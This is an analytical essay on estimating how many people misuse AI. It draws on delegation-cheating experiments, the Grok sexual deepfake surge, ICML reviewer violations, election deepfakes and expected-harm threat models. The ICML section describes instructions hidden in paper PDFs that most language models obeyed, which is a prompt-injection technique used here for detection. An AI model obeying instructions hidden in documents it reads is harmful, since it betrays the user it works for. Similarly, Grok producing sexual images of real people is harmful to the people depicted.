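Köbis and colleagues attribute their results to the *moral cost* of lying, the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen by others, as dishonest. Someone who turns a dial towards profit doesn't have to spell out the lie, as they would by writing "if I roll a one, report a six", and can claim to have asked only for a good result. Agne Kajackaite, an economist who was not involved in the research, told Scientific American that lying hurts people's self-image, and that nudging someone else to lie may hurt it less.

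Vague instructions could make cheating feel less wrong for two reasons. People may not know exactly what the machine will do, or they may know but be glad not to have to say it. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested the two separately with 788 people and the same seven-position dial. Half of the participants could see a table of the false rolls each setting would produce. Independently of that, half had a dial marked "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" instead of "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

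The table had no detectable effect on how much people cheated, even though they used it. Those who had it tried 7.5 settings on average, compared with 2.8 for those who didn't, and predicted their winnings more accurately. The labels did have a large effect on how much people cheated.

| Setting | Labels "accuracy" and "profit" | Labels "honesty" and "cheating" |
|---|---|---|
| Fully honest reporting | 11% | 30% |
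| Maximum over-reporting | 31% | 20% |
| Average position on the dial, from 1 to 7 | 4.8 | 3.6 |

Ignorance of what the machine would do therefore did not make cheating easy. People cheated less when they had to choose an option called cheating, which fits the second explanation.

The experiment also helps to answer a common objection to the original study, that turning a dial towards profit is not a request to lie. The objection is evidently right about some people, since the share choosing full honesty almost tripled when the labels were explicit. But even with explicit labels, 70% asked for at least some false reports, and a fifth asked for as many as possible.

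It is less clear whether they were deceiving anybody. The instructions said to report the rolls, but the researchers also provided a setting marked "maximize cheating", which seems to present cheating as an option. Participants reported little guilt whichever labels they saw. Some may have treated the dial as part of a game, in which case they were not misusing anything. The evidence on the dial also comes from overlapping teams, as two of Engelmann's co-authors had worked on the original study.

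A quarter of people cheated when they had to write explicit rules, five times as many as when they reported for themselves. Vagueness doesn't explain this difference, which Köbis and colleagues had not expected. It may be because people who write rules decide once, in advance, while people who report for themselves can cheat only by entering a false number just after seeing the true one.

#### Which acts resemble the dial

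Most AI misuse that needs a specific fake is more like the rules or the plain-language requests than the dial, because the user has to describe the fake. A customer who wants a picture of a spilled drink, for example, has to ask for one. A request for "a complaint that will get my money back" is closer to the dial, because the software can supply the lie. Köbis and colleagues cite a real example, a tool that wrote product reviews and turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims. In December 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission approved a final order against Rytr, the company that sold the tool.

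People can also cheat without giving dishonest instructions by choosing a dishonest assistant. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, participants saw how various assistants had reported earlier rolls and preferred those that had lied. They were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A similar preference could lead people to apps that advertise what other tools refuse to do.

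### How much people cheat without AI

The 5% rate of lying among people who reported their own rolls is very low for this kind of task. Gerlach and colleagues combined 565 experiments on dishonesty and estimated that 52% of people lie in the average die-roll task. They based this on how many people reported the lowest outcome, which nobody has a reason to invent. For example, if 600 people roll a die, about 100 should roll a one, so if only 50 report a one, about half of those who rolled it must have lied.

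This method is unreliable in small studies. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023) describes one with 60 participants, of whom only about four would have had the lowest outcome by chance. None reported it, so the analysis recorded all 60 as liars. Gerlach's team corrected some errors, excluded studies where too few people would have had the lowest outcome, and arrived at an average of 50%. The paper's deeper objection is that such an average depends on which experiments researchers happened to run. The experiments in this one ranged from Franciscan nuns rolling dice to people in 16 countries who could lie to win a chocolate.

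Privacy probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 50%. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) found significantly less lying when researchers could see the true outcome. The control group in the AI experiments may have been unusually honest because the dice were on a screen, where researchers could see the outcome. That would make the increase with AI look larger than it would be in private.

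Comparing the money people took avoids having to count liars. Across 90 experiments with more than 44,000 people in 47 countries, Abeler and colleagues found that people take only about a quarter of what they could gain by lying. In Engelmann's experiment, honest reporting paid 35 pence and maximum cheating paid 60. With the "profit" label, people earned 51 pence on average, so the share of the possible gain that they took was

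$$\frac{51-35}{60-35} = 64\%.$$

With the "cheating" label they earned 46 pence, or 44% of the possible gain. Both shares are well above the quarter found in the 90 experiments, even though people in those experiments could lie without anyone being able to prove it. The participants and procedures differed, but this is good evidence that the dial increases cheating.

#### Larger sums

Cheating as much as possible in the die-roll experiments earned people only 25 cents, so they may not have taken the lie seriously. Abeler and colleagues found that people's reluctance to lie hardly changed when the payoff was 500 times larger. Gerlach and colleagues, who included other kinds of task, found that the size of the reward does matter. Neither analysis included people instructing AI. Real fraud, such as claiming a false refund, can earn far more than 25 cents but can also lead to prosecution.

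#### Victims

Evidence on whether people cheat less when someone else is harmed is also mixed. In almost a dozen of the experiments that Abeler's team reviewed, the money came from another participant instead of the researchers, and the amount of lying was about the same. But Gerlach and colleagues list harm to others among the things that affect dishonesty. In the tax task, 22% of requests were for cheating even though it took money from the Red Cross, but losing a few cents does the charity little harm. The 25% and 22% can't be used to estimate how many people would make a fake nude of a classmate. Only 1% to 2% of adults say they have made one of anyone.

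#### Believable lies

In another experiment by Abeler and colleagues, people drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two outcomes. When the researchers raised the real chance of the better outcome from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied to claim it rose by almost 30 percentage points. People seem more willing to tell a lie that others will find plausible. If this also applies to faked evidence, more realistic image tools could make more people willing to send a fake, as well as making fakes easier to produce.

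### Breaking a clear rule outside the laboratory

Reviewers for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) knew the rule on AI use, whereas participants in an experiment can reasonably wonder whether the researchers mind cheating. According to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*, reviewers said which of two policies they were willing to follow, and the organisers then told each of them which one applied. Policy A banned any use of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to follow Policy A.

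To find violations, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF of every paper telling a language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so that a reviewer would almost never use both by accident, and a person checked every match. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that 506 reviewers who had agreed to the ban submitted 795 reviews containing the phrases, and put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001.

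The 795 reviews that broke the ban on AI were about 1% of all reviews. The rate of rule-breaking was higher than that, because many of the other reviews came from people who were allowed to use AI. The organisers' announcement implies a total of about 80,000 reviews but does not give the number under the ban. If half were under the ban and each reviewer wrote four, then 2% of the reviews under the ban broke it, and 506 of the 10,000 reviewers under the ban, or 5%, broke it at least once. A different split would change both figures.

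The count of 506 is a minimum, whichever denominator is used. The trap worked only if a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer without removing the phrases, so anyone who rewrote the text could have escaped detection. In tests, most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, but the trick was public knowledge for almost the whole review period.

Only 51 of these 506 reviewers, about 10%, had used a language model in more than half of their reviews. Some may have run out of time on one paper. Others may have accepted the ban because authors who wanted AI-free reviews of their own papers had to be willing to follow Policy A themselves. As a penalty, the organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers.

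#### Broken rules and deceived victims

Agarwal and colleagues say they are not judging the reviewers' intentions or the quality of the reviews. The hidden phrases can't show whether a reviewer read the paper closely and used a chatbot only to tidy the prose, or submitted a chatbot's verdict without reading the paper. Using a chatbot to tidy the prose still broke an accepted rule, so it counts as misuse, but it might have done the paper's authors no harm. Submitting a chatbot's verdict on an unread paper deceives people whose careers may depend on the result.

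Conferences also have different rules. In 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of language models, and said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use. A review that broke ICML's ban could have been acceptable at ICLR if the reviewer had added a sentence disclosing the use.

Studies that use paid survey workers also differ in whether they allow AI help. The rates of AI help in the previous section include studies that allowed it, so they are not rates of cheating. If a study forbids AI help, a worker who submits a chatbot's opinion as her own breaks the rule and misleads the researcher.

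The list experiment in Vietnam, which asked students explicitly about using ChatGPT to cheat on schoolwork, estimated that about 24% did so. In the die-roll task, a quarter of the instructions were to cheat, but the student estimate is so imprecise that the similarity may be a coincidence. The students also had quite different motives and risks from people playing for cents.

A faked refund claim involves an explicit lie and a definite victim, so the reviewers and survey workers are not a good guide to how many customers would send one. The rise in AI-doctored claims that the fraud-detection firm Forter reported doesn't show how many would, either. A retailer could find out by investigating a random sample of damage claims, including ones that aroused no suspicion, and counting the customers who sent fakes.

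## Counting misuse in records of real AI use

Most conversations with AI tools are private, so outsiders can rarely sample what people ask for. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an exception because it answers publicly when users mention its account in replies on the social network X. At the start of 2026, a great many people used it to make sexual images from other people's photographs.

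At most about 0.6% of X's monthly users could have requested the images Grok posted at the peak. In a later sample of accounts that had asked Grok for any kind of image, about 4% had obtained a sexual image of a real person. Much of the difference arises because the first percentage is based on all monthly users, including hundreds of millions who never asked Grok for an image.

### What set off the surge

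People who made sexual deepfakes used to have to find a suitable tool, upload a photograph, generate the fake in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, the photograph was often there already, and Grok's reply was itself a public post. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. At least a quarter were requests for images. Of the replies that mentioned Grok, 97.5% were to somebody else's post.

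In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) of the New York Times found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. The newspaper used two AI models to analyse 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to detect women and the other to classify whether the image was sexual, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

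The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, also counted images of men and children and arrived at a higher figure. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the 20,000 images CCDH sampled at random, or 65%, were sexualised. Grok made about 4.6 million images over the 11 days studied, which implies about three million sexualised ones.

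Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a third count, in which the researcher Genevieve Oh found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour over one day in early January. That is about 160,000 a day, compared with the newspaper's estimate of 200,000 and CCDH's of 270,000. The estimates are close enough to trust the rough scale, given how much the definitions differed.

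The dates make the surge an imperfect natural experiment on ease of access, meaning a change that researchers did not arrange but can still learn from. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Grok account had been able to edit photographs since about April 2025. On 23 and 24 December xAI also added a button that let people open any image on X in Grok's own website and edit it there. Both changes came before most of the nine quieter days. The number of requests rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini.

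Easy access therefore made the surge possible, but publicity seems to have started it. For months, many people had a tool that could do this but didn't know it could or hadn't thought of trying. They resemble the invented shoppers who were willing to cheat but never had. A count of misuse in the autumn of 2025 would have missed nearly all of them. Musk's picture was also a joke about himself, which may have made the same edit seem harmless when people tried it on strangers.

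X and xAI told the commissioner that "adversarial users" had deliberately got round their safeguards. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European organisation that also published Bouchaud's report, disputes this, saying that simple, direct requests worked. If so, users needed neither skill nor persistence, and many may have been casual misusers. In its privacy assessment, xAI rated the occasional sexual deepfake as a low risk, and the commissioner found that it had not considered what would happen if many users made them.

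### What the limits changed

On 8 January, or 9 January by some accounts, X and xAI stopped people without a paid subscription from getting images through the public Grok account. xAI says that it also began blocking sexual deepfakes of identifiable people on that account on 8 January, and that it extended the block to every other version of Grok on 14 January.

Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly after the first limit. The share that was sexual also fell. In samples collected by AI Forensics, about half of the images showed people in underwear, bikinis or similarly minimal clothing at the turn of the year, compared with fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. Verified users accounted for 22% of the images before the restriction to subscribers and nearly all afterwards.

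These figures help separate the effects of the two limits. If verified users had carried on while everyone else stopped, the number of images would have fallen by about 78%. The sexual share would have stayed near half, unless subscribers wanted different pictures from other users. The block probably explains much of the fall in that share, but the fashion may also have been fading, and there was no similar group of unaffected users for comparison.

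The restriction to subscribers also limited who could request the images. Social Media Today, citing a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which now owns X and xAI, reports that about 4.4 million people pay for X Premium, fewer than 1% of X's users. If most verified users are subscribers, this group requested more than a fifth of the images even when everyone could request them for free.

Neither limit ended the problem. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still produced milder versions. They also reported on 22 January that Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private, although xAI says the block had covered both for a week by then. In March, X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The commissioner replied that the starting total was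 unclear.

### Why 65% and 3% are not comparable

A later count produced a much lower share. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, researchers at Delft University of Technology collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could still retrieve the pictures for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which it seemed that a user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had supplied one. A human reviewer checked all of these and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

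The 65% and 3% figures count different things, so they don't show that abuse fell. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH counted any photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, or with sexual fluids. CCDH did not look at the requests, so it could not distinguish an altered photograph of a real woman from a picture of an imaginary one. If somebody asked Grok to invent a model in swimwear on a beach, the picture would count towards the 65% but not the 3%.

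| Count | Period | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | A person in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | A photorealistic sexualised person, real or invented | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | A sexualised image of a woman | At least 41% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13 and 14 January | A person in minimal clothing | Under 10% of images |
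| *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* | 19 February to 27 March | A user asked for a sexual image of a real person and got it | 2.94–3.05% of conversations |

The checking also differed. The Delft reviewer rejected 42% of what the AI model had flagged, which lowered the share from 5.3% to 3%. By then only subscribers could use the public account to make images, and the block was in place, so the 3% describes what still got through. The two AI Forensics figures, which fell from about half to under 10%, are a better guide to the change because the organisation appears to have used the same definition both times. Researchers could find out how much of the remaining gap is real by applying the Delft definition to a sample of images from early January.

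About 81% of the targets in the Delft study appeared to be women, whereas people who said in a survey that they had shared sexual deepfakes named men more often. The study classed 22.7% of targets as private individuals, but that figure is unreliable because the AI model that assigned the roles was right only 52% of the time. Most of its errors came from confusing private individuals, content creators and people in the "other" category. Human annotators also often disagreed about who was a private individual. The researchers consider the figure conservative because some of the supposed creators may have been private individuals, but the model may also have labelled other people as private individuals by mistake.

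Other evidence suggests that most targets were not famous. An AI model recognised a public figure in only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample. However, the sample covers every kind of image, and the model would miss many minor celebrities.

### From images to people

Bouchaud counted the people asking as well as the pictures. The 20,000 images in the sample came from 8,500 accounts, or about 2.4 images each. There appears to be no public count of accounts for the whole surge, so any estimate has to assume how many images the average account requested:

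$$\text{share of users} = \frac{\text{sexualised images}}{\text{images per account} \times \text{users}}.$$

The figure of three million images is CCDH's estimate. Social Media Today reports 520 million monthly users in December 2025. SpaceX reports about 550 million for March 2026, a total that covers X and Grok together, and says 117 million of those people used Grok's AI features.

| Images per account (assumed) | Accounts | Share of 520 million monthly users | Share of 117 million Grok users |
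|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000,000 | 0.58% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 0.19% | 0.85% |
| 30 | 100,000 | 0.019% | 0.085% |

The first row is an upper limit, because three million images can't have come from more than three million accounts. Three images per account is more realistic but still cautious. A random sample includes only some of each account's images, so it makes accounts look less active than they are. If Bouchaud's sample was close to random, and people who wanted sexual images were about as active as other requesters, the true average was at least 2.4 and probably a good deal higher.

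Even an exact number of accounts would not show how many people had misused Grok. The estimate of three million images includes some of imaginary people or the requesters themselves, which inflates it, but it also leaves out everything people made in Grok's private app, which lowers it.

The estimate also doesn't measure willingness, since many of the 520 million probably never heard what Grok would do. The 0.19% covers only 11 days and one tool, so it doesn't contradict the 1% to 2% of adults who say they have ever made a sexual deepfake.

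#### A direct count of accounts

The Delft researchers could count accounts directly. Of the 19,998 accounts in their sample that asked Grok for an image, 839, or 4.2%, had obtained at least one sexual image of a real person. The formula that links people and requests shows how this fits with the 3%. These accounts had an average of 1.82 confirmed cases, and all requesters together had an average of 2.50 image conversations, so

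$$s = \frac{p \times m}{n} = \frac{0.042 \times 1.82}{2.50} \approx 0.031.$$

Unusually, the share of accounts is higher than the share of conversations, because 669 of the 839 accounts had only one case each. Those 669 accounts produced 44% of all cases, while the nine busiest produced 309 cases, a fifth of the total. Without the cases from those nine, the share of conversations would drop from about 3% to 2.4%, but the share of accounts would barely change.

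The sample contains only some of what each account did, so it doesn't show that the 669 were casual misusers and the other 170 determined ones. Somebody who made such images every day could appear in it only once. Because the sample is incomplete, more than 4.2% of these accounts may have made at least one such image during the five weeks.

The 19,998 accounts are also not typical of people with access to an image tool. Nearly all must have belonged to paying subscribers, and a sample of conversations is more likely to include people who use Grok a lot. The 4.2% is a good estimate for active, paying users of one permissive tool, but would be a poor one for the general population.

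### Company records, private use and refusals

AI companies hold far better records than outsiders can collect. For a published usage study, a company can sort a large sample of private conversations by topic, but this gives only a share of requests unless the company also counts accounts.

Companies don't always know how much their products are misused. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked how many harmful deepfakes users had made in the standalone version of Grok, xAI said it had no reliable way of telling. X said that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts containing non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material after users in Canada reported them.

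That number is a poor guide to how many such posts there were. X had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada, at least 1.7% of its monthly users worldwide, and 1.7% of CCDH's three million images would be about 50,000. The 126 posts belong to a narrower category than CCDH's, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about 400 to one. An image is removed only if somebody notices it, reports it and gets X to act. In an earlier audit cited by the Delft researchers, X promptly removed test images reported as copyright breaches, but after three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

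Enforcement reports, such as counts of banned accounts, have a different bias. They are useful evidence about determined and professional misusers, but they can't show how many ordinary people misuse a tool once or twice. X says it suspended accounts that broke its rules repeatedly or egregiously, so someone who made one image and stopped is unlikely to appear in its figures. Organised Russian and Iranian operators ran the campaigns that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026.

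Outsiders who study private use have to rely on what people choose to share. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. According to the commissioner, other people can see what someone makes in the standalone version of Grok only if that person shares a link. If the 2,000 conversations came from shared links, they may differ a lot from the millions that nobody shared.

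Deleted posts cause a similar problem. In the Delft sample, either users or X had removed the pictures from 1,436 conversations. If all those conversations had contained a sexual image of a real person, the share would have been 5.8% instead of 3%. That is very unlikely, but abusive images are presumably more likely than others to be removed.

Refused requests matter more for estimating willingness. The Delft researchers studied only conversations in which Grok produced an image, so their data omit anyone it refused. Suppose 100 people ask for a sexual image of a colleague and the tool refuses 90 of them. A record of finished images would include only ten of them. If a better filter refused 99, the record would include only one, although the same 100 people had asked. A company that logged its refusals could count all 100 and see how many gave up after the first refusal.

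Intent is easier to infer for sexual deepfakes than for most other misuse, because a request for a sexual image of somebody else is itself strong evidence of misuse, although the person depicted might have agreed. A request for a picture of a spilled drink looks the same whether the user wants a false refund or an illustration for a café's staff manual. Researchers can't tell from a log of chatbot essays which students had promised not to use AI. Counts based on logs will therefore be most complete for acts that are recognisable from the request alone, and a company that reports little fraud may be unable to detect it.

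### AI images in elections

Researchers who count AI images in elections have to judge whether the person posting meant to deceive anyone. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there, including fact-checkers, journalists, political consultants and influencers. They then classified AI portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious or hidden, and whether the portrayal promoted or attacked the candidate.

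Only hidden use of AI is likely to deceive. An obviously artificial video of a politician dancing may be flattering or cruel, but few viewers will think it happened. A realistic fake of a politician taking a bribe or a film star giving an endorsement is meant to fool people. The fact-checkers and journalists had mainly expected hidden attacks, but saw relatively few. Creators in India often made their use of AI obvious, with a label or a cartoonish style, to protect their reputations and reduce the risk of legal trouble.

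That doesn't show that ordinary people are equally careful. Many of the creators worked in politics, advertising or social media and had professional reputations to lose, unlike anonymous users. They also had a reason to play down deception when talking to researchers. Being open about AI use also makes little difference to the victims of sexual deepfakes. The images Grok made on X could humiliate the people in them even though anyone could see that Grok had made them.

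In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2026) measured how common AI images were in one campaign. They collected 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, and their detector flagged 5.9% of the images as AI-made. They call all of these deepfakes, although many were simple logo edits or overlays that did not show a real person doing anything.

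The detector's errors require the same kind of correction as careless survey answers. In a test on images from the same collection, it recognised 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real images. The true share $t$ therefore satisfies

$$0.059 = 0.779\,t + 0.008\,(1-t),$$

which gives about 6.6%. The total hardly changes, but about one in eight of the flagged images was probably real. Anyone who used the detector to accuse individual posters would make a lot of mistakes.

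An AI model then sorted the flagged images by the message they seemed to convey. The researchers distinguish this message from the poster's real motive. About half of the images (49.4%) were benign or unrelated to politics. Harmful political images received only 0.1% of all views on X. Realistic fabrications, the category closest to hidden deception, were less common than some other categories but got more views than most of the openly political ones.

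AI images made up 9.2% of the images posted by right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those posted by left-leaning accounts. Much of that gap arises because most of the left-leaning accounts' images were on Bluesky, where AI images were rare among all groups. On X alone, the shares were 9.7% for right-leaning accounts and 6.5% for left-leaning ones. These are shares of images, not of people, and a person who posts an AI image may not have made it or know that it is fake.

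The researchers also counted the AI images each X account posted. Accounts that posted only a few posted mostly benign ones, while several of the most prolific posted mainly images that were defamatory or suggested a conspiracy. To limit spam, the researchers had left out accounts with fewer than 100 followers, which must have excluded many ordinary people too.

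## Turning a rate of willingness into a threat model

The harm people do by misusing an AI tool depends on how many are willing to, how often they try, how often they succeed and how bad the results are. Multiplying these gives an expected harm, which lets us compare thousands of petty cheats with one person planning a massacre. Surveys and experiments put rough limits on the number of petty cheats, but almost nothing limits the estimate for the would-be mass killer.

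### Whom current threat models assume

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI risks with guidance from more than 100 experts. Nearly everyone it describes misusing AI is a professional, a criminal or both. Scammers clone voices, political actors spread extremist views, and criminal groups and state-sponsored hackers attack computer systems. Ordinary people appear mainly as victims, for example when they send money to an impostor posing as a loved one.

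There are a few exceptions. Schools have reported pupils using "nudify" apps to make and share fake pornographic images of classmates, most of them girls. Bengio and colleagues also cite an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than those written without it. Writing a truthful complaint with AI isn't misuse, but AI might also make a false complaint more persuasive.

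In the discussion of biological and chemical weapons, a "novice" is someone with little scientific training who gets help from AI. The novice has ordinary skills but is assumed to want a weapon, which is not an ordinary intention. The only open question in the scenario is whether a model could help to make one.

The leading developers take a similar approach in their safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage risks as their models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as "High capability" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Anthropic's has safety levels based partly on a model's knowledge and abilities in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields, and Google DeepMind's has "Critical Capability Levels" in several fields. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, these thresholds depend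 on what a model can do, not on how many people would misuse it.

This makes sense for weapons, though not for petty deception. A developer can test a model before release but can't test its future users.

OpenAI also publishes reports on people it has caught. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) looks at patterns in threat actors' behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". This is a good way to expose an organised campaign, but it would miss most one-off misuse. A follow-up, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), explains that threat actors typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several AI models in one operation. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) announced that OpenAI had banned a cluster of accounts that had promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

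The Russian operators whom OpenAI exposed in October 2026 were plainly professionals. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that they used ChatGPT to update their bosses. The only ordinary people in that case were the sham institute's local staff, who were unwitting. According to Antoniuk, their original research seems to account for much of what the institute published.

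Like other enforcement reports, these describe the organised threats the company was looking for, so the people in them aren't a sample of everyone who misuses AI.

### Multiplying people, attempts and harm

A threat model that covers both ordinary people and professionals can divide users into groups and add up the harm expected from each:

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_{g} N \times w_g \times a_g \times c_g \times h_g.$$

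$N$ is the number of users, $w_g$ is the share of users who are willing and belong to group $g$, and $a_g$ is the average number of attempts each of them makes. $c_g$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h_g$ is the harm done by each success. The average $a_g$ also counts willing people who never try, such as the 85 invented shoppers who would send a faked photograph but never had.

Suppose a service has one million users. The table gives invented figures for one year, with one unit of harm equal to a faked refund of about $20. The number of successful acts is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success.

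| Group | Share of users | People | Successful acts each | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 3% | 30,000 | 2 | 1 | 60,000 |
| Determined misusers | 0.01% | 100 | 50 | 10 | 50,000 |
| People who would attempt a catastrophe | 0.00001% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 million | 100,000 |

In the last row, one user in ten million would try to cause a catastrophe. A service with a million users would therefore have 0.1 such users on average, or about a one in ten chance of having one. Each makes one attempt, which has a 1% chance of succeeding and causing $2 billion in damage.

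The three totals are similar only because the invented inputs were chosen to make them so. But the example shows that a group can't be ignored just because it has few members or because each member does little damage. There are 0.3% as many determined misusers as people in the two larger groups combined, but they cause 45% as much harm. A random survey of 10,000 users would include about one determined misuser, and a researcher might well discard that person's answers as a mistake.

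The catastrophic total also differs in kind from the other two. Casual misusers will do roughly 60,000 units of harm every year, which a company can budget for. The 100,000 units expected from a catastrophe combine a 99.9% chance of no harm with a 0.1% chance of 100 million units. Someone who cares only about average losses would treat the rows alike, but a government might reasonably spend more to prevent a disaster that society could not easily recover from.

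#### Which inputs have evidence behind them

A company knows how many accounts it has, which is close to the number of users. Estimates of the share willing to misuse AI are rougher. Between 1% and 2% of adults say they have made a sexual deepfake, and about 2% of people in two online samples said they had knowingly shared made-up news in the past month. In a die-roll experiment, people told an AI to cheat for a few cents in a quarter of their instructions. These are rates for different acts, so the 3% in the example is reasonable for petty misuse in general but isn't an estimate for any specific act.

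Records of public AI use give some idea of the number of successful acts. In the sample of Grok requests from early 2026, accounts that obtained sexual images of real people did so 1.82 times on average. The nine busiest accounts, 0.045% of all accounts that asked for an image, averaged 34. The invented figures of 2 acts for casual misusers and 50 for determined ones are similar, although the sample covered only five weeks and included only some of each account's activity.

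The chance of success is harder to estimate. The Grok sample left out refused requests, and experiments on how often models carry out dishonest requests go out of date with each new model. Even when a model complies, the deception may fail, as it did with the faked video of crabs.

Harm per success is mostly a matter of judgment. A café can price a false refund, but the humiliation of a schoolgirl whose classmates pass round a fake nude has no market price. Suppose that one in every hundred acts by casual misusers is a sexual deepfake, and that each does as much harm as 100 false refunds. The total harm from casual misusers then rises from 60,000 to 119,400, although the number of people and acts hasn't changed. A different judgment about the harm of a deepfake could raise or lower the total as much as the results of another large survey.

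The next table shows how far the results move when some of the inputs change.

| Group | Low inputs | High inputs | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misusers | 1% willing | 25% willing | 20,000 to 500,000 |
| Determined misusers | 0.001% willing | 0.045% willing | 5,000 to 225,000 |
| People who would attempt a catastrophe | 0.01 people, 0.1% chance of success | 1 person, 10% chance of success | 1,000 to 10 million |

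The high total for the catastrophic group is 10,000 times the low one, compared with 25 times for casual misusers. Anyone who uses this model to argue that catastrophic misuse matters most, or hardly at all, relies mainly on guesses about two numbers.

Experience so far doesn't narrow those guesses much. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If the first table's figures applied to all of them, about 70 people would attempt a catastrophe each year and an average of 0.7 attempts would succeed, so the chance of a year with no success would still be about 50%. Several years without a success are better evidence than one, but people had weaker models for most of that time, so an attempt may be more likely to succeed now.

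### The case for concentrating on rare actors

The worst harms usually take far more skill and patience than petty deception. Some experts cited by Bengio and colleagues argue that a novice seeking a biological weapon would still have to acquire equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out complex procedures. A person who gives up after one refusal is unlikely to get through all that. If these experts are right, the threat comes from a small number of determined people, and the share of the public willing to lie hardly matters.

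AI could weaken this argument by supplying some of the missing skill. In one test, OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In a developer's 2025 study, people who had an AI model without the relevant safeguards did substantially better than people who had only the internet on tasks that stood in for steps towards acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies of this kind found little or no effect, but they had small samples and tested models that are now out of date.

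Experts still disagree about whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or mainly helps novices. If it mainly helps skilled attackers, the model needs a higher chance of success for a few people. If it mainly helps novices, the model needs a larger number of people who could make a serious attempt, and even a very small share of willing people in the general population matters. In either case, casual misusers don't become dangerous in this way, because they don't intend to carry out an attack.

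#### A few accounts share most of the falsehoods

Persistence matters for political falsehoods too. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) matched 16,442 Twitter accounts to American voter records and followed them from August to early December 2016. It counted links to "fake news" sites, which look like news outlets but lack their editorial standards. About 16 people, or 0.1% of the accounts, posted 79.8% of these links. The median member of this group tweeted 71 times a day, compared with 0.1 times for the median account in the whole sample.

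*Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) repeated the analysis with 664,391 voters during the 2020 election and found nearly the same thing, which makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke caused by the small number of people in the top group. This time 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links. About 5% of the voters followed at least one of these "supersharers", who supplied nearly a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower.

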